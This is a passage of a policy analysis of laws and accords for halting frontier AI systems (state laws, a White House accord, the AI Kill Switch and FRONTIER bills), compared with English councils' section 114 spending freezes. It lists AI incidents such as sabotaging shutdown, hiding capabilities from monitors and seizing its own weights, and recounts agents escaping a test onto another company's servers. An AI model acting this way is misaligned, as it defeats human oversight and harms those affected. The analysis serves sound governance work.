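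The auditor must not have a financial interest in the company, and the fee must not depend on the result. The company must give the auditor access to unredacted material and, within 30 days of receiving the report, publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the report to assess the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel", nearly the same wording as in SB 1047.

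In Illinois, an auditor could report that a company's safety chief has no authority to stop a release. The company would have to publish that criticism, subject to redactions, but would not have to grant the authority. Latham & Watkins suggests that developers preparing for the law consider a chief AI safety officer, board oversight and written procedures for escalating incidents. The law may encourage companies to appoint such officers, but it does not require them to. Like the California and New York laws, it lets each company decide whether to promise to halt a training run or release. A federal law could displace all three.

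### Whether the laws reward smaller promises

In these states, a company that promises to stop training at a threshold takes on a legal risk that a company with a vaguer framework avoids. SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its framework but not for making it less demanding. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's approval.

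Since SB 53 took effect, Anthropic and Meta have weakened their promises to halt, and OpenAI has left its own out of its Frontier Governance Framework. The timing is consistent with the law having caused these changes but does not prove it. Anthropic gave other reasons, and a $1 million fine is tiny compared with the cost of delaying a frontier model. The lawsuits, investigations and bad publicity that could follow an official finding of breach probably matter more than the fine. It is also unclear whether SB 53 had made Anthropic's old promise binding, because that depends on whether the policy counted as the framework the law requires.

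In Europe, a regulator has some power to reject an inadequate framework. Signatories to the Code have committed to a state-of-the-art framework, and Article 55 requires a company to reduce systemic risks whether or not it has promised to. If a signatory set its threshold so high that no model would ever reach it, the AI Office could find that the company had not met its obligations. The office would need enough technical knowledge to defend that finding against a company that knows its models much better.

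The reply is much weaker in the United States. California can penalise a large developer for failing to publish a compliant framework, but compliance mostly means addressing the ten required subjects. The framework must include thresholds, though very high ones would probably pass. The ban on misleading statements applies to companies that exaggerate their precautions, so a company can still openly promise little. New York can demand more detail, and Illinois's auditors will check whether a company has complied, but neither state's law sets a minimum level of safety.

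SB 1047 would have given companies a reason to keep their safety protocols as strong as their competitors'. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have considered whether its protocol was worse than those of developers with comparably powerful models. A company that weakened its protocol on its own would have damaged its defence. If all the leading developers had weakened theirs together, the comparison would not have counted against any of them, but the ban on unreasonably risky releases would still have applied.

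## The White House accord and the federal bills on stopping AI systems

Congress has not passed a law that requires a frontier developer to stop a training run or hold back a dangerous model. In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Donald Trump. The accord commits them to internal checks and outside audits but does not explicitly give anyone the power to halt anything. Two bills in the House of Representatives would each give a cabinet secretary that power, though only one clearly covers training.

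### What the six companies signed

Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX-owned xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

Each company agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes. First, internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. Fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from the teams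 and the auditors and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

The September text had no dates, but officials and the companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. Each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The board committee's deadline is less firm, since the White House statement quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* says that each company "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January to review compliance.

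Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every December date before an auditor had examined any model. The accord also sets no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company chooses its own auditor. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards.

The accord creates no legal duty and has no penalties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. A state might try to enforce it indirectly by arguing that a company that signed the accord and ignored it had misled the public, much as California has accused OpenAI in a lawsuit of failing to follow its own policies.

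### The three lines model

The accord resembles the three lines model, which banks and many other industries commonly use to divide responsibility for risk. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains how AI developers could adopt it.

The first line is the people who make and sell the product and manage the risks of their own work. In an AI company these are research leads and product managers, and above them executives such as the chief scientific officer. The second line is the risk, legal and compliance staff who advise and challenge the first line, usually under a chief risk officer. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports directly to the board.

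The model is meant to solve part-time directors' dependence on executives for information, a problem that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee also has. Internal auditors give directors a source inside the company that does not answer to those executives.

Most of the accord fits this pattern, but it uses an outside auditor instead of an internal one. Schuett thinks that companies need both. Outside auditors may lack context, companies may not want to show them sensitive research, and an external audit usually records the state of things at one moment. During a training run that lasts months, the AI model may become dangerous between audits.

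There is little evidence that the three lines model reduces risk. Regulators began recommending it after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, and in a 2021 survey of heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 96% of those at financial institutions said their institutions had adopted it. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it works. Critics argue that second-line staff are often too close to the staff who bring in revenue, know too little to challenge them, and see only what the first line chooses to show them. Several layers of checking can also leave everyone assuming that somebody else is in charge.

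Schuett's article was theoretical, and no big technology company or AI laboratory appeared to have adopted the model at the time. He still expected the model to uncover some risks that nobody was managing. OpenAI's failure to connect the warning signs before the July attack suggests that some risks do go unmanaged.

### Whether any layer can stop a run

None of the four layers mentions stopping, pausing or delaying anything. Under the accord, the internal team and the board committee must both ensure that the problems they find are "remediated", and sometimes the only way to do that is to stop. If the monitoring of a training run failed, for instance, the team could argue that the run had to wait until the monitoring worked again. The company's promise to "empower" the team supports that argument.

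An executive could answer that engineers can repair the monitoring while the run continues, and the accord does not settle who is right. It has no rule for a disagreement between the team and the chief executive, and it does not require work to stop while the board committee considers the matter. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is much more definite because it makes a pause the default when staff are in doubt about a serious breach.

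The three lines model has the same limitation. Schuett places a legal and compliance team in the second line only if it cannot make decisions. The executives and the board, which can replace the chief executive, keep the power to stop work. A company could follow the model without giving anyone below the chief executive the authority to stop a run.

The board committee is the layer most likely to gain real power, since a board can delegate authority to it, but the accord does not require the board to do so. OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware already allow a committee to halt releases, but that committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, and the accord calls for a committee of "the board of directors". OpenAI may count the existing committee as meeting the accord, or set up a second one at the company with weaker powers.

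### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. It would require large developers to be able to shut down their models and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. The company would carry out the order itself, and the bill would not give officials direct access to developers' servers, according to Anadolu Agency's report on the bill.

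#### Which companies and systems it covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), as posted on Lieu's website, covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices. It applies only to companies that run such a system, offer it to outsiders through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It exempts purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses.

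The revenue test can be read in two ways. If each model must have earned $500 million by itself in the previous year, a model released this year can't qualify, however dangerous it is. On a broader reading, a company qualifies through its older models, and the duties then apply to all its expensive systems, including unreleased ones. The broader reading suits the bill's purpose better. The Department of Homeland Security could settle the question when it updates both definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days and then every year.

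#### What a company must be able to do

A covered company would need the technical ability to stop the model from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring graduated responses to evidence of a credible risk, including slowing the model, reducing its computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving services that depend on it to an earlier version.

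The bill does not mention training. An order to stop a model from running would interrupt reinforcement learning, during which the model has to act, but would not obviously affect pretraining. The bill also does not require a company to name an officer who decides when to use the switch or to set conditions in advance for using it.

#### What would trigger an order

The secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

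- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it does something unintended that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights

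Only the second kind of incident requires a minimum level of harm. Read literally, the fourth would cover a coding agent that cheated on a routine task, because cheating was not the developer's goal. The company would have to report the incident within 15 days of learning of it, and the secretary could respond with an order. Any order would have to be proportionate, so the secretary would probably not issue one for a trivial incident, but companies might still have to file many reports.

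The sponsors describe a power to act against a system that "can cause catastrophic harm" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill's text is narrower in one respect, because something must already have gone wrong. The secretary could not order a halt if tests showed that a model could help build a weapon but the model had not yet misbehaved.

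#### Orders, appeals and fines

Before issuing an order, the secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company must comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has carried out the order. Officials then verify this by audit, inspection or other means.

The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days from the date of the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. Fines run up to $2 million a day for breaking the bill's general rules and up to $20 million a day for breaking its rules on emergency orders. The larger fine would be a serious expense for a company with tens of billions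 of dollars in revenue, but the company could afford it for a few days.

The orders have no time limit, and the bill doesn't specify what a company must show before it can restart. The secretary could therefore keep a model off indefinitely, subject to the court's review, or allow it to be switched back on after an hour without explaining why the danger had passed.

### The July attack as a test of the bill

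The bill's supporters often cite the attack on Hugging Face, but Anadolu Agency concluded that it would not necessarily have triggered the emergency powers. All four kinds of incident have to occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour), and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they broke out.

A good reason for the exemption is that developers should try to provoke sabotage and deception in a safe setting, and they would do less of this if every success counted as a reportable incident. The drafters may not have had the attack in mind, since the text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in and eight days before OpenAI admitted its involvement.

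The government could still have argued that the test ended when the isolation failed, and that everything after that was a loss of control. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", and OpenAI no longer controlled the environment once its agents were on another company's servers. OpenAI could have answered that "other structured testing" is a separate category, which the bill does not define, and that the agents were still working on the tasks they had been given. A court could accept either argument. Congress could remove the doubt by exempting a test only while the model stays inside the test environment.

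The fact that one of the models was unreleased would probably not have mattered, provided that OpenAI qualified through its other products.

Timing would have been a bigger problem. If the 27 June alert had counted as an incident, OpenAI's report would have been due on 12 July, when agents were already inside Hugging Face. An order after that date could have stopped the models from running, but OpenAI was already shutting them down by the last week of July. A halt would have been most useful between 27 June and 11 July, when only people inside OpenAI knew there was anything to stop.

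### Objections to a mandatory switch

The fullest public argument over kill switches concerned a different bill, Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act. It would require any advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch, but would let the developer decide whether to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy, a Republican, tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Senator Rand Paul objected that an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into tools for analysing prescriptions. He proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first. Kennedy refused, arguing that another study could delay action further.

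Paul's objection is much weaker against Lieu and Moran's bill, which leaves out small developers and cheap systems. But many businesses may depend on one large model, so switching it off could still interrupt medical or financial services. The bill therefore requires the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and lists milder measures than a complete shutdown. Those measures would work in an emergency only if customers had a usable backup.

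Lieu argues for federal authority on the grounds that "we are moving from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions". A system that moves money or runs code can do damage before anyone has read its output, so he wants the government to have a clear process for stopping it. Moran supports continued development and calls the bill a matter of stewardship. Several advocacy groups, including ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, support the bill, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. Most of the cosponsors PolicyRisk lists up to early October are Democrats, but the list includes the Republican Anna Paulina Luna.

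### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a broader bill on the same day, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It would move most of what California, New York and Illinois require into federal law and add an emergency power to stop development. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it "a visibility bill at heart" with "a big stick attached".

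Its duties increase with a company's size. Any company that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model must publish a report on each new model it releases and report serious incidents. A "large" developer must also publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year. A company is large if, over three years, it has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This definition would cover many start-ups whose revenue is too low to meet California's test.

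A new official in the Department of Commerce, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. This would partly remove the incentive the state laws give companies to promise less in their frameworks. The Under Secretary could include conditions for a halt, but the bill does not require it.

#### Faster reports and licensed verifiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it knows enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. Loss of control of a model counts even if nobody is hurt, and the bill exempts tests only when the incident consists of the model deceiving its developer. The July attack would therefore almost certainly have been reportable. If OpenAI's staff had recognised a loss of control on 27 June, the report would have been due on 30 June, 11 days before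 the break-in began.

Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years must also hire an "independent verification organisation", licensed by the under secretary, to assess their risk management continuously. The verifier can demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and its work covers models that the company uses only internally. At least every six months, it sends a report to the company and the under secretary at the same time, so executives cannot edit the report first.

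If the verifier determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. This is the closest any federal proposal comes to designating a person who must report such a risk. However, the verifier is an outside organisation, and the company may continue training while the secretary decides what to do.

The developer pays the verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient. To offset this, the bill requires the under secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to carry out. The standard is still vague, because safeguards count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and a developer can nearly always claim enormous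 benefits.

#### The power to suspend development

The emergency power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The minimum harm, as in California's SB 53, is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The table compares this power with the one in the AI Kill Switch Act.

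| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders the halt | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | An incident has already occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| What can stop | Running the model and access to it | Development, deployment and internal use |
| Duration | No limit | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, renewable on a new finding |
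| Restart condition | None | Set out in the order |
| Challenge | Request to the secretary, then the appeals court | Administrative hearing, then a federal district court |
| Maximum fine for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day, with criminal liability if wilful |

The FRONTIER Act has the better design for a halt. It covers training and lets the government act before an accident, and the company knows from the start what it must do to resume. But its trigger is harder to meet. The July attack caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so the secretary would have had to show that the same models could soon do far worse.

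The secretary also has to justify the order at any hearing, which would require technical evidence from inside the company. The verifiers' reports are probably the most important part of the bill, because without them officials would depend on the developer's own account of its model.

In return, the bill would bar states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic AI risk. Its summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the target. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue over breaches, and general laws would still apply, so California's case against OpenAI could probably continue. The bill would also be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

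### Stalled talks in the Senate

Neither House bill appears close to a vote. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists only that bill's introduction and its referral to two committees. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

Senate majority leader John Thune, commerce committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate Senate bill in September. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), they discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions, and letting the secretary send government auditors to test products. They also discussed a role for the federal courts when the government wants to block the release of an unsafe model. By 29 September the talks had stalled,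 and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce anything before the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

On the same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which would make safety reviews mandatory. Cruz objected, and Warner promised to keep trying, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). One senator can block such a request, so the objection does not show how many senators oppose the bill.

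Other members of Congress want to go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a permanent ban on developing "superintelligence", meaning systems that match or exceed human cognitive abilities or could dominate humans, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

Any of these bills would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. In September Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and argued that the government already had adequate powers.

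### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei proposed his own legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the November essay announcing Anthropic's delay. Developers would have to assess their risks and submit to outside testing, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block a risky training run. A company that had trained a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

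The first few proposals overlap with the FRONTIER Act. The waiting period would start automatically after an advance in capability, without anyone having to prove that the model is dangerous, which makes it different from everything in the House bills. It would give evaluators time to look for problems before the model affects its successor. Deciding what counts as "much stronger" would be difficult, since a company could release a series of small improvements and claim that none of them qualified.

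David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term describes rules that end up serving the industry they are supposed to restrain, often by keeping out competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford evaluators and long assessments more easily than a start-up can, and a compulsory wait for everyone would put it at less of a disadvantage than waiting alone.

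But Anthropic would also be among the first companies the government could stop, and rules that apply only above a high level of spending would spare most start-ups. Trump objected to the industry's calls for regulation in September, saying that strong rules would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The same kind of rules seem unlikely to both ruin the leading developers and entrench them. Whether Amodei's plan would protect Anthropic from competition depends mostly on the thresholds and on who pays for the evaluators, and Congress could change both.

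### A halt under export controls

The government had already forced a withdrawal without any of these bills. On 12 June 2026, the Department of Commerce used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice, even though an executive order issued that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

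The episode gives some support to Trump's view that existing powers are enough, because a company did take its models out of service. It also supports Lieu and Moran, who cited it when they introduced their bill. Export controls were not designed to stop AI systems, and they have none of the FRONTIER Act's time limits or written conditions for restarting. They also offer no obvious way to stop a company from training a model in the United States with American staff.

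### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have meanwhile voluntarily given outside assessors access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

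These assessors could probably serve as the independent evaluators that the accord requires by the end of December. They are also better placed than an annual auditor to notice a problem during a run. But unlike bank examiners, METR's staff do not work for a regulator that can order a stop. If they found something alarming in a training run, they could tell Anthropic's management and later the public, but the run would continue until an executive or the board decided to end it.

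## The English council finance officer who must freeze spending

In England, a council's chief finance officer can stop it from signing any new agreement that costs money. Section 114 of the Local Government Finance Act 1988 requires the officer to act when the council looks likely to spend more than it has. The officer does not need permission from the chief executive, the councillors or a court. No law gives an employee of a frontier developer a comparable duty.

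Councils have used the procedure often enough to show that the freeze is firm once it starts but has tended to start late.

### The test and the duty to report

The officer must make a report if it appears that the council's spending in a financial year, including proposed spending, is likely to exceed the resources available to pay for it. Those resources include borrowed money. Because the duty depends on a forecast, the officer does not have to prove that the money will run out. The forecast rests on figures that an auditor can check, and AI developers have no obvious equivalent to those figures.

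The officer must perform this duty personally. A member of the officer's staff can do it only if the officer is absent or ill, and the officer chooses the deputy in advance. A chief executive therefore can't take over the decision or pass it to a more obliging colleague.

The officer must also report unlawful spending, or an unlawful course of action that is likely to lose the council money. People usually call all of these reports "section 114 notices", although the Act does not use that term, as Turner points out in *No such thing as a s114 notice*. Before reporting unlawful conduct, the officer must consult, as far as practicable, the head of the council's staff (usually the chief executive) and the monitoring officer, who watches for illegality. Neither can block the report. The Act requires no consultation before a report that the council is about to overspend.

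The officer then sends a copy of the warning to the auditor and to every councillor, so the council's leaders cannot keep it from their political opponents.

### What stops, and for how long

The ban starts on the day the copies go out. During what Part VIII of the Local Government Finance Act 1988 calls the prohibition period, the council may not enter into any new agreement that may involve spending "at any time". A contract signed during that period in June would break the ban even if the first payment was not due until the following April.

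If the council signs a contract during the freeze, the law treats it as having had no power to do so. The supplier might then be unable to enforce the contract, so suppliers also have a reason to respect the freeze. California's SB 53, by contrast, only allows for a fine afterwards.

Since 2003 the officer has been able to authorise exceptions, but only for an agreement likely to improve the situation, keep it from getting worse or prevent it from happening again. The officer must authorise each exception in writing, identify which ground applies and explain why. Councillors and the chief executive cannot grant exceptions.

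Existing contracts continue during a freeze. When Woking, a council in Surrey, issued a notice in 2023, it told suppliers to send invoices as usual and kept paying wages and pensions. Woking Borough Council's *Intervention and improvement* lists other spending that could continue: urgent spending to protect vulnerable people, a minimum level of the services required by law, and projects fully funded by outside grants. The council described the freeze as stopping "all but essential spending", which is broader than the Act's ban on new agreements.

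A report about unlawful conduct has a narrower effect. The council must stop that conduct and has no power to make payments that result from continuing it, but other business can go on.

After the officer reports a likely overspend, the full council must meet within 21 days to decide whether it agrees and what to do. It cannot delegate this to a committee. Part VIII also requires the council to tell its auditor when and where it will meet, and afterwards what it decided.

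The ban ends on the first business day after the council finishes considering the report. If the councillors miss the deadline, the ban stays in force, so they cannot end it by refusing to meet. But it ends even if they meet, reject everything the officer wrote and do nothing, because nobody has to show that the budget now balances.

This restart condition is weak because the council only has to discuss the problem, not fix it. But the officer's duty continues, so a council that ignores the problem may soon receive another notice. Croydon, in south London, has issued three.

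### Qualifications, staff and protection from dismissal

The finance officer must belong to one of six named accountancy bodies or another that the government has approved. The Act exempted people already doing the job when it came into force. Membership gives the officer professional obligations that do not depend on the chief executive, and an officer who neglects them can lose the qualification.

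The council must also give the officer whatever staff, accommodation and other resources are "in his opinion" sufficient for these duties. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, has no staff of its own.

Council finance officers used to have stronger protection against dismissal. An independent person had to investigate first, and the council could act only as that person recommended. The government proposed abolishing this requirement in 2013. The Chartered Institute of Public Finance and Accountancy (CIPFA), the main professional body for public finance, warned that this could undermine the officer's duty to ensure financial probity (Russell, 2014, *CIPFA warns on impact of DIP reforms*). In 2015, regulations replaced the investigator with a panel that includes at least two independent people. The full council must consider the panel's advice before it votes on a dismissal,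 but can reject that advice.

A finance officer still has more security than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, whose post had no published protection against removal. But the rules protecting finance officers cover only formal dismissal, and a chief executive can put pressure on them in other ways.

### Woking in June 2023

Woking has about 100,000 residents. On 7 June 2023 the borough council's interim finance officer reported a deficit of £1.2 billion, when the council had £16 million of core funding for the year, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Woking Borough Council issues section 114 notice* (2023). The council owed £1.8 billion. It had borrowed to redevelop the town centre and a housing estate, to buy property, and to lend to outside organisations and to the 24 companies it wholly or partly owned.

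The council's external auditor, Grant Thornton, gives the fullest account of what went wrong in its *Report in the public interest on the council's governance arrangements* (2024). The council's borrowing from the Public Works Loan Board, a government lending facility, rose from just over £400 million in the 2017 financial year to £1.8 billion by August 2022. The largest project, Victoria Square, needed more than £700 million of loans, and its assets are now worth about £205 million.

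The test in section 114 did not catch this earlier, partly because the figures used in it were wrong. English councils must set aside money every year towards repaying their debts. Woking set aside far too little, largely because it assumed that its companies would repay what they owed. Most of them made no profit, and they used new loans from the council to pay interest on earlier ones. Grant Thornton concluded that a prudent calculation would have shown the borrowing to be unaffordable, particularly after 2016.

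The finance officer was responsible for those figures and for reporting a likely overspend. Other safeguards relied on the same person. The government lender did not ask what a loan was for and accepted the officer's assurance that Woking could afford it. Some councillors then took comfort from the lender's agreement. The officer was also the internal auditors' main contact and had not raised concerns with them about the investments. The external auditors at the time completed no audits of the accounts after 2018/19.

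Grant Thornton found that the finance officer in post from 2014 to March 2023 failed to act in 2020/21, when it should have been obvious how serious the position was. She kept assuring councillors that the council could cover the required charges. In 2021 outside advisers warned that the policy was vulnerable if the companies could not meet their costs, but the council did not act.

The government commissioned a review of Woking in January 2023 and sent in commissioners in May, two weeks before the interim officer issued the notice. By then, most of the damage was in loans and contracts that the ban could not undo. A report in 2020/21 would not have undone those either, but it would have barred new ones for a time and told every councillor about the problem. Woking had been willing to offer a £250 million loan facility to a developer whose company had £100 of capital.

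The freeze did not solve the council's financial problems. Local Government Lawyer's *Borough council needs unprecedented level of support from government* later put Woking's debts at £2.1 billion. The government agreed in principle to support of £235.1 million for 2023/24 and £95.6 million for 2024/25. Its powers to direct the council last until May 2028, much longer than the spending ban, which ends after one council meeting.

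### An officer who agrees with the chief executive

Pressure on people who disagreed contributed to the failure at Woking. Current and former councillors and staff told Grant Thornton that Ray Morgan, chief executive until 2021, did not welcome challenge, and that people who disagreed either came to agree or lost influence. Morgan had been the finance officer until 2007. He had proposed keeping that job after his promotion, which would have made him responsible for reporting on his own spending, but the council reversed the arrangement after a scrutiny committee challenged it.

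But Grant Thornton found that the senior officers also had a "firm belief" that the risks were acceptable, and that this belief was central to the failure. Most of them had worked together for many years and had little experience elsewhere. Outsiders sometimes reassured them too. In 2019, a team from the Local Government Association, which represents councils, praised the finance officer's approach to commercial risk, though it also recommended improvements.

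Legal protection helps officers who see the danger and fear the consequences of reporting it, but not those who think the chief executive is right. Woking's report came from an interim officer, who probably found it easier to issue because they had no past assurances to defend.

### Northamptonshire and Birmingham

Northamptonshire County Council issued two notices in 2018, in February and July. They were the first from any council since 2000, according to the Institute for Government's *Local government section 114 (bankruptcy) notices*. The government sent in commissioners between the two notices, and in 2021 it replaced the council with two new councils. The second notice shows that the officer can freeze spending again if the first freeze has not solved the problem, and that a few weeks without new spending agreements can do little for a council whose regular spending is too high.

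Birmingham, one of Europe's largest local authorities, issued its notice in September 2023. The main reason was an estimated bill of £650 million to £760 million for equal pay claims by women whom the council had underpaid. Here too, an interim finance director made the report. Critics have since argued that the estimate was too high. If they are right, the officer may have frozen spending because of an overestimate, the opposite of the error at Woking.

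A mistaken freeze does fairly little harm in itself, because it is short and leaves existing contracts alone, but the greater harm comes from what follows. In Birmingham, commissioners arrived, the council made deep cuts to services, and council tax rose by about 10% in 2024. An officer deciding whether to report has to expect consequences like these, even though section 114 doesn't require them.

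### Why the notices come late

The Institute for Government's timeline lists 14 notices up to November 2023, two in 2000 and 12 from 2018 onwards. Nearly all were for budgets that would not balance. The Institute found some degree of financial mismanagement behind every notice, but it also cites cuts in government funding and rising demand for social care. Councils had usually made poor decisions for years before an officer could see that a whole year's budget would fail.

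In *The responsibilities of the section 151 officer*, Harbord recalls serving on the working party that made recommendations for section 114. (A section 151 officer is a council's chief finance officer, whose post comes from section 151 of an earlier Act.) By 1988 a growing number of finance officers no longer sat in their council's senior management team, and the working party wanted the full council to hear from them before it made a decision. Harbord expected few reports, and expected them to address particular projects rather than give general warnings. Used that way, the power could have stopped a bad investment before the council committed to it. The overspending test instead covers a single financial year, so it can miss a ruinous 50-year loan that doesn't unbalance the budget in the year the council takes it out.

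Officers also have reasons to delay. *Statement from Rob Whiteman, CEO, CIPFA to Chief Financial Officers* repeats CIPFA's guidance that a notice is "a last resort". During the pandemic, CIPFA (2020) advised that a report should not normally be necessary while the council was in talks with the government that could solve the problem. Both statements correctly added that the officer's legal duty had not changed, but an officer who reads both "last resort" and "shall make a report" can easily find grounds to wait.

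A section 114 report can also harm the council financially. *Local government finance*, by the law firm DWF, describes commercial contracts that count such a report as a default. The other party may then end the contract or make the council hand over its shares in a joint venture. These clauses treat the report as a sign of insolvency, which in DWF's view it is not, and they penalise the council for issuing the warning even if its finances have not worsened.

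Finance officers can also come under pressure from colleagues. In a CIPFA survey of 487 public sector accountants, 57% said they had felt or come under pressure to act unethically at least once, according to Public Finance's *Over half of public sector accountants under pressure to act unethically* (2018). Of those, 8% had fully complied and 28% had partly complied. The most common examples included supporting over-optimistic budgets and playing down risks, either of which could easily make a council appear not to meet the section 114 test.

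*Majority of finance professionals pressured into acting unethically, says survey* (Public Finance, 2018) reports the survey's early findings on where the pressure came from. Line managers were responsible in 42% of cases, chief executives or chief finance officers in 30%, and the board, cabinet or council in 15%. Chief finance officers can therefore be a source of the pressure as well as its target. Threats often concerned promotion or disciplinary action. The figures do not show how many officers suppressed a section 114 notice, because the questions were not about section 114 and accountants with a bad experience may have been more likely to reply.

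The published notices may also make the law look less effective than it is, because no notice appears when the threat of one persuades councillors to cut spending in time.

### Government support since 2024

Government support has probably taken the place of some notices since Nottingham's in November 2023, the last on the Institute for Government's timeline. Councils in difficulty can ask for "exceptional financial support", which is usually permission to pay for daily services by borrowing, selling assets or using money meant for buildings and equipment. The government granted 18 councils £1.4 billion in such support for 2024/25, compared with £75.8 million for all councils in 2018/19, after adjusting for inflation.

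Once a council has permission to borrow, its resources cover its spending and the officer no longer has to report. Somerset's finance officer wrote that the council could not balance its 2024/25 budget without this support, and the government allowed up to £76.9 million. The Institute thinks it likely that some councils would otherwise have issued notices, but accepts that this is hard to prove.

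The officer's duty still matters here because it gives the government a reason to negotiate before a freeze begins. The government's support spares residents a sudden stop in spending, but it leaves the council with more debt or fewer assets, and the full council never has to hold the meeting that a report would have required. The officer has followed the law, which is unchanged, but the government has changed the facts to which the legal test applies.

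### Accounting officers and ministerial directions

Central government in Britain has a different rule. Each department's most senior civil servant, usually the permanent secretary, is also its accounting officer and answers personally to Parliament for its spending. Treasury rules require the accounting officer to object if a minister wants spending that would be irregular, improper, unworkable or poor value for money. If the minister insists, the officer asks for a written instruction, known as a ministerial direction.

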